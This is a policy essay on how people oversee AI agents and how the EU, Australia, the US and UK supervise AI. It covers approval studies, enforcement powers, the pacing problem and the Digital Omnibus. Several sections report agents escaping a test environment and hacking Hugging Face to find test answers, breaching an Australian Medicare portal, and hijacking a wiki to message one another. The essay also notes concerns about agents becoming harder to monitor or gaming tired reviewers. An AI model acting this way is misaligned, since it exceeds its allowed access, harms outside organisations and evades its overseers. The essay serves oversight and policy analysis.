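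It is unclear why they approved so much more when the agent asked. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the main risks, but the experiment can't show this. Turan's model can't explain it either, because they saw fewer prompts than the step-by-step group, and even 18 prompts is below a capacity of 25.

Overreach is not always harmful. In the step-by-step group, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help. But people in the rules group also went against their own stated wishes, approving 24 of the agent's 56 requests to do something they had earlier said it should never do. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works. The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, and people might write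 firmer rules after an agent had caused them a loss.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reported.

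This may mean that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. But some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, since a person who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to object. The Decoder judged that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still leave the agent alone in about 91% of turns. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier, also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users who switched to automatic approval may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

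None of these figures measures whether people interrupted at the right moments. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users stopped and what share of its good work they cut short. These are the same two rates that measure how well a reviewer judges single outputs.

Many practitioners combine several kinds of oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 74% said they manually review the changes an agent has made, and 77% said they look more closely at higher-stakes requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. However, 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, and it is hard to decide when to interrupt an agent if its own account is the main evidence.

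### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failure that the machine can't handle. Someone who approves an agent's work all day loses track of what it is doing and, over time, may lose the skill to do the work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues add that if companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, agents could learn to produce the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve.

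The evidence for these claims varies. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a single session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from personal accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility, not as something they observed.

One reply is that, instead of approving every step, people can approve a plan before the agent starts, deal with exceptions while it works, and inspect and undo its changes afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of this, including limits on what an agent may do without approval and reviews of whole batches of work. So the disagreement is mainly about whether people will stay alert and skilled enough to do this well.

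The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with them. A plan is short and concerns the user's goal, which the user understands better than a shell command. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is of limited use unless a person or other software checks that the agent kept to it.

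People can deal with exceptions only if someone notices them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If a monitor's warnings become less reliable, people who rely on them will miss more exceptions, however alert they are.

Recovery has the most concrete support. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed rather than a list of commands, and the agent can also inspect and undo its recent changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes had not reached the real files, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often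 as without it and interrupted the user less. The tests did not measure how carefully tired users would read the final list of changes.

Undoing changes works for files but not for everything an agent does. Once an agent or an outsider has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS requires permission before an agent opens sensitive files. In the welfare office, a similar system could hold the updated claimant file until an official had checked it, but it couldn't take back the letter sent to the landlord.

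*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying an agent's actions largely by whether anyone can reverse them. Its twelve classes run from reading data, through sending messages and moving money, to creating other agents. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that reads data without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click, though the sensitivity of the data can change that ranking.

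Hsu and colleagues' working draft also sets a stricter test for claims of human approval. A bank could claim that people approve an agent's important actions only if its logs showed them taking time over requests and sometimes editing or refusing them. The bank might also plant harmless errors to see how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers approved by reflex, the agent would count as more autonomous, whatever its settings. The draft adds that an agent that stops in a tested safe state when something goes wrong may be safer than one that hands control to an unprepared person. Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that the scheme reduces harm, but it would let a bank's supervisor ask for more evidence than the existence of an approval button.

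The reply to Mitchell and colleagues is strongest where people can see and reverse what an agent has done. Where they can't, someone still has to approve the action beforehand, and the warning about tired and unpractised reviewers fully applies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest assigning these approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output, rotating staff, and having them regularly do the work without AI. In the welfare office, an official with no interest in closing the case quickly could read the actual letter before the agent sent it, and let the agent look up the address on its own.

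## How public supervisors find out what is happening and act on it

A public supervisor is seldom in a position to stop an individual AI output, unlike an official who reads an AI agent's letter before it goes out. It learns about AI systems from companies' documents, incident reports and complaints, and checks this information by asking questions, inspecting or testing. It may then order a correction, take a product off the market or impose a fine. If the initial information is incomplete, the checks and any action that follows are weaker.

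### What reaches the AI Office

The EU has built an unusually full system for monitoring general-purpose models and acting on what it finds, which the AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Office gets much of its information from the documents and risk assessments that the AI Act requires of providers. For the most advanced models, the risks include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

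The Office can also get information without going through a provider's management. People and businesses can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, people who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool, and firms that build on another company's model can report that company. The Office promises to keep what they send confidential. These channels could matter more than their modest place in the Act suggests, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a safety document is wrong.

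Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### From a question to a fine

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over providers of general-purpose models, in rising order of severity:

- Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information.
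- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

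The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The GDPR has a higher ceiling of 4%, but its enforcement depends on 27 national authorities, and critics consider some of them too poorly staffed to enforce it consistently.

A provider can also be fined without breaking any safety rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough, The Next Web reported. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that officials can interview a company's staff during an investigation.

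The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access or orders changes. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Christoph thinks this approach could produce real changes without years of litigation, but warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

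The power to demand access makes a practical difference. In early 2026 the EU spent months asking for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried governments, before the company agreed in June. At the time, the Office could only ask, and a provider faced no legal consequences for being reluctant. A Commission spokesperson had said that once the Office's powers began, it would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

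### Who supervises the rest

The AI Office is responsible for only a minority of AI systems. Under the bans and transparency rules now in force, it supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the others, except those used by the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor covers. For example, the AI Office checks whether a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model tells users they are talking to a machine, while a German authority checks this for a chatbot that a small German firm builds on the same model.

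These national bodies are called market surveillance authorities, a term from product safety law. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website that follows AI compliance. Their work will grow in December 2027, when the rules for listed high-risk uses start. Some deployers will then have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the national authority. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for these assessments.

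In its August announcement, the Commission did not say how many of the 27 member states have working authorities. It said only that effective enforcement will depend on governments designating them properly and giving them adequate resources. The omission is serious because a person who suspects that a hiring tool in their country uses a banned technique needs a national office with staff who can investigate. The law alone does not provide one, even though it applies equally in every member state. Shadow AI Watch expects companies that operate in several countries to face inconsistent supervision where states have fallen behind.

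Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, have a narrower role. Under Article 77 of the Act, they can obtain the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to tell whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. They will have little to request until the high-risk rules apply.

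Two other bodies advise the enforcers. The AI Board brings together the member states, which compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at its meeting on 18 November. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable terms of 24 months. The Panel can prompt an evaluation of a model by issuing a formal alert about systemic risks, but it cannot fine anyone. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Several such incidents had occurred that summer.

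### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of the test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

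Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and went to law enforcement, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

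Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the officials used the new powers for the first time in late August, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

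OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Office makes such requests under Article 91, so an incomplete or misleading answer could itself lead to a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

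The questions to the two companies were more specific. The Commission wanted details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. In November, Uuk reports, a spokesperson listed further questions:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices
- what the companies knew about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

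By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said on the record that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

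A formal investigation would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the duty to report incidents, although he considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far. Lawyers quoted in October also doubted that the Act covers what happens during testing.

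The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, takes the other side. It points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the breaches as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. Letting a laboratory experiment without filing reports makes sense as long as the experiment stays inside, but the reason for the exemption is much weaker once a model has entered another company's systems and affected people outside the laboratory. A court might still hold the Commission to the exemption's wording.

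### A small staff and the companies' own word

When the Office's powers began, the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff, according to Stan. More than 30 companies were answering the first requests, so the unit had about one person per company, and it also had to test models. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office. Forkast put the Office's total staff at about 165, including lawyers and paralegals, after a recruitment drive for 40 contract staff.

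It is hard to say how many people the Office needs. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The whole Office now has only about that many staff, and it also supervises AI systems built into large platforms. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June. Christoph adds that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so the Office cannot simply hire contractors to make up the difference.

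With so few people, the Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter in November, civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about evaluation results and the computing power they have used. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

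The Hugging Face case supports their complaint. An outside company detected the break-in, but almost everything else the public knows about it came from OpenAI. An official with only OpenAI's account could check whether it was consistent, but would need logs or access to the models to find out whether it left anything out. Companies can also miss incidents in their own systems, and even an honest declaration would then omit them. Küsters argues that reading a model's written reasoning may reveal misbehaviour in one run, but that this is very different from raising an alarm in time across millions of runs.

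In another case, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to one another. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

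Critics in Europe have attacked the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In its guidance, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that the Office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. "So, in one important way, nothing changes in August", it adds. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has also rejected the idea that the law is too weak and described the existing rules as adequate for rogue agents. In September, Regnier reminded companies that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

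This is a reasonable way to handle most technical questions, because an engineer may explain a testing method more fully in a meeting than in a letter that a lawyer has checked. The Office has also not been especially slow by the standard of earlier EU enforcement. The main duties for large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. More than 30 information requests in the first four weeks compares well with that record.

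The reply is less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Office had already found their voluntary documents insufficient. By the Commission's own test, it was then time to use stronger powers. The Commission used them to ask more questions, and four months after its powers began it had announced no formal proceedings against either company. It may have had good reasons, including the unsettled exemption for research. It also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and a fine on an American AI company could provoke him again.

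### Eighty-four days in Australia

Because of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar events and found one in Australia. The dates below come mainly from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards usual in public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal covers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had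 found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. This was 84 days after the breach, which happened on 18 June US time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

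The government lost more time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the flaw after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

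| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The four weeks after 12 August are the hardest to defend, because the company knew about a weakness in a government server that others could have exploited. But the longest delay came from OpenAI's failure to detect the breach, and a strict reporting deadline would not have shortened it if the deadline ran only from when the company found out. A rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents as well as report on them. A reporting deadline would also not have shortened the nine-day delay inside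 the government, where the email went to an inbox for routine tips and the institute with the most relevant expertise was among the last to hear.

In response to the breach, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. The public has the timeline because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the minister responsible released almost 100 pages. Australians have so far learned more from this request about who knew what, and when, than Europeans have learned about the German wiki.

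### Supervision by request in the United States and Britain

The United States has relied on voluntary access and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the temporary restrictions on the two companies were meant to keep their technology from America's adversaries.

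The US government therefore took models off the market within days, whereas the EU has only warned that it could. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners and do not require a company to report an incident, explain its tests or correct a safety failure. A company may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products, so Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The EU process is slower, but a provider can read in advance what officials may ask and what they can do if it refuses.

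Many British regulators have legal powers over particular uses of AI. The Information Commissioner, for example, can compel answers and impose fines, but only where an organisation handles personal data. The AI Security Institute, a well-regarded technical body within the government's science and technology ministry, tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release and depends on companies' agreement.

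| Body | What it can demand | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission, for general-purpose models | Information, interviews, access to models and source code | Corrections, withdrawal, recall, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| National authorities in the EU, for most other AI systems | Documents and access for evaluation | Corrections and fines |
| US government | Early access, if the company agrees | Export controls, which can force a withdrawal |
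| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law | Nothing by law |
| UK Information Commissioner | Information about the handling of personal data | Corrections and fines under data protection law |

British ministers have come under pressure to legislate since the summer's incidents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister was overstating this. If a developer trains on unlicensed material, the owners may sue, but the law does not forbid training models.

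Narayan's argument also concerns where companies build models, but the summer's victims were elsewhere. OpenAI did not need a data centre in Canberra for its agent to enter an Australian server. If a foreign company's agent broke into a British agency's systems in the same way, the police could investigate the hacking and the Information Commissioner could ask about any personal data. But no British regulator has a general power, like the one in Article 92, to make the developer hand over the model for examination.

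## Why rules fall behind the technology

Britain could give a regulator the power to examine a foreign company's model, but a new law often takes years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Scholars call this gap the pacing problem. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) traces it to three causes: lawmakers tend to act only after serious harm, regulators know less than developers about how the systems work, and a system's danger depends on how people use it. For example, a customer-service chatbot carries little risk until someone starts using it for mental health advice.

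David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained the problem with waiting until regulators know more in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could still change its course cheaply but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested heavily and people have arranged their lives around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

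### Early and late rules in the past

Both halves of the dilemma have precedents. Britain began to regulate powered road vehicles in 1861, about twenty years before the first modern motor cars. An 1865 Act, written for heavy steam engines, required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle, and Parliament did not exempt light motor cars from such restrictions until 1896.

The telephone is an example of the harm that late regulation can do. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, but the US Congress did not regulate the market until 1910. By then, Americans were making ten times as many calls per person as in 1895. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, call the 1910 law discredited and blame it directly for AT&T's telephone monopoly.

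Radio was twenty years younger than the telephone, yet governments met in Berlin to discuss rules for it in 1906, ten years after Marconi first demonstrated it. Black and Murray attribute the different treatment of the two technologies to scarcity. Radio stations compete for a limited range of frequencies, whereas a telephone company could always put up more copper wire. Black and Murray find that governments now step in before a product reaches the market mainly when it threatens public safety, as with medicines and self-driving cars. Otherwise, governments usually let the market develop first. No Western government wanted to be the first to regulate the internet, and by around 2010 a few large platforms effectively controlled life online.

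Late regulation is partly a choice. When governments regulated radio, they did not understand it much better than the telephone, but they had a familiar reason to act.

### A hundredfold in two years

AI has made the usual timetable of legislation look especially slow. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can do by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts the model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the growth during the making of a law would be

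growth = 2^(months to make the law / 3.6)

If a law took 24 months, about 6.7 doublings would occur in that time, or roughly a hundredfold increase. Even if it took under eight months, the increase would be about fourfold.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had put it at about 196 days over its whole record and about 131 days since 2023. Over 24 months, those rates would give increases of about 13 times and 48 times. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The task lengths were less certain, since one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

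A hundredfold increase in task length would not mean a hundredfold increase in harm. The tasks come from programming and AI research, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. Progress is also less even on work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

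Data from everyday work inside AI companies also give a lower figure for task length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

Harm also depends on who can use a system, what safeguards it has and what an organisation lets it decide. The Universal Credit advances model would delay foreign nationals more often than British ones regardless of how long a task the newest models could do. Apps that undress people in photographs have done serious damage, though they cannot work for hours unaided. The doubling time is more useful as a warning that if a rule assumes AI systems cannot do something, the assumption may be out of date before the rule applies.

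### What the drafters of the AI Act pictured

A legislature that acted faster could still have written the wrong rules. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, borrowed much of its method from product safety law. A provider states what its system is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose, and puts it on the market. This method suits products with a specific purpose, such as a lift, a heart monitor or a tool that ranks job applications.

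The EU's draft AI Act did not suit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months after the draft and which people used for whatever they liked. Within months ChatGPT had spread through education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy, and the EU sped up its negotiations to deal with the kind of model behind it. Currie and colleagues also write that generative AI "spurred" the AI Act, but the draft already existed. The member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to it, according to the European Parliament's research service.

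The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. To pick out the most dangerous models, it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) doubts that this threshold is as precise as it looks, because only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. The threshold is also based on a guess that danger grows with computing power, which would no longer hold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less.

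AI agents fit neither approach well. Suppose a welfare office buys a general agent for its paperwork, and a manager later tells it to sort claims by urgency, a purpose the provider never gave it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The office would then have to test and document software it did not build, and it might not notice that an ordinary instruction had changed its legal position.

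The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made one part of the Act depend even more on intended purpose. AI in a product now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Lawmakers wanted to keep features meant only for convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk category.

In the same law, however, lawmakers looked beyond a system's intended purpose when they banned systems that generate intimate images without consent. The ban covers systems built to make such images. It also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Lawmakers could write this rule because they could already see the harm. A similar rule for agents might require providers to guard against what an agent could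 foreseeably do with its access. That would be much harder to apply, since an agent with a web browser and a password could foreseeably do almost anything.

### Regulatory imagination

The drafters in 2021 needed what some scholars would call regulatory imagination, the ability to think of uses, harms and instruments missing from a regulator's current rules. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers have each described part of this ability.

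In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019) describes two ways in which technology disrupts law. It exposes gaps in existing rules, and it gives regulators technical tools that can support rules or even replace them. He therefore treats law as one part of a wider "regulatory environment". This environment includes normative signals, such as speed limits, which set out what people ought to do. It also includes non-normative signals, such as devices that stop cars from exceeding those limits, which change what people can do.

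Both kinds of signal appear in human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act uses a normative signal by requiring providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. The DWP used a technical measure when it hid the risk score from its officials. A regulator who thinks only about rules would overlook the second option. But a technical measure can be harder to challenge than a rule, because the people subject to it may not know it exists. Brownsword therefore makes the rule of law part of his proposed reinvention, along with new institutions.

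The idea that whole countries share visions of the future comes from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard. In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, she and Sang-Hyun Kim called these visions "sociotechnical imaginaries." American officials mostly presented themselves as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. These visions affect policy before anyone drafts a rule, because they determine which risks officials look for and which benefits they would be reluctant to lose.

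In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) examined the visions of AI in three EU texts: the 2019 ethics guidelines, which distinguished a human in the loop from a human in command, the AI Act, and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. They looked at the benefits and dangers each text attributes to AI, and who is trusted to keep it safe. They argue that the EU now shares Silicon Valley's belief that technology can solve social problems, and has made large technology companies partners in regulating themselves. They warn that these companies could capture the regulatory process.

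The code of practice gives some support to the view that regulators and companies work as partners, since it is voluntary and the AI Office depends heavily on what providers report. But a comparison of texts can't show how officials behave. The Commission has since used binding powers to demand information from more than 30 companies, which is hard to reconcile with a simple partnership.

Individual words can also narrow what a regulator imagines. In *The Artificial in “Artificial Intelligence”*, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) accept that law needs metaphors to make sense of anything unfamiliar, but argue that three common ones mislead lawmakers.

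- "Intelligence" encourages people to treat a system as a person and to misjudge how far it acts on its own account.
- "Black box" directs attention to the inside of the model and away from the people who built it and put it to use.
- "Hallucination" makes a false output sound like a symptom of illness, when many such errors are foreseeable results of design choices.

The choice of metaphor can affect who is held responsible. If a chatbot is said to "hallucinate" a court case, the error seems to be nobody's fault. Novelli and colleagues prefer the term "deferential hazard", which draws attention to the product's design and to how users can be expected to rely on it. A regulator who thought in those terms might ask why the provider released a product that presents guesses as confidently as facts.

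Their objection to "black box" fits the advances model well. The department set the threshold, chose the training data and decided to keep the model running, and an outsider could examine all of those decisions without looking inside the model. Their account of "intelligence" has held up less well. They describe AI output as a simulation of competence with language, which is narrower than intelligence. The models that found a new software flaw and broke into Hugging Face did much more than write convincing sentences, and a regulator who expected only fluent writing would not have prepared for that. It is also hard to prove that a metaphor caused a particular rule, since lawmakers might have made the same choice without it.

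### The Digital Omnibus

Rules can also fall behind when they have been written but regulators are not ready to apply them, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes on 19 November. The European Parliament reports that it approved them the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

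| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national scheme for supervised testing in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

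Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the postponement. The first was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, which is much easier than proving compliance from scratch. In May 2023 the Commission requested these standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development, according to the Parliament's research service.

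The second reason for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks this mattered more, because providers can show compliance without a standard, but the law needs someone to enforce it. Her view also assigns blame more fairly, since the governments that voted for the delay had helped to cause it.

Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, but she argues that one suited to a hospital may be almost meaningless in a school. The bodies that check products are scarce, and few are qualified under several laws at once. A start-up that doesn't know which checks apply to its product may be just as unsure in December 2027. She does praise the ban on intimate images, because lawmakers identified a specific problem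 and fixed it.

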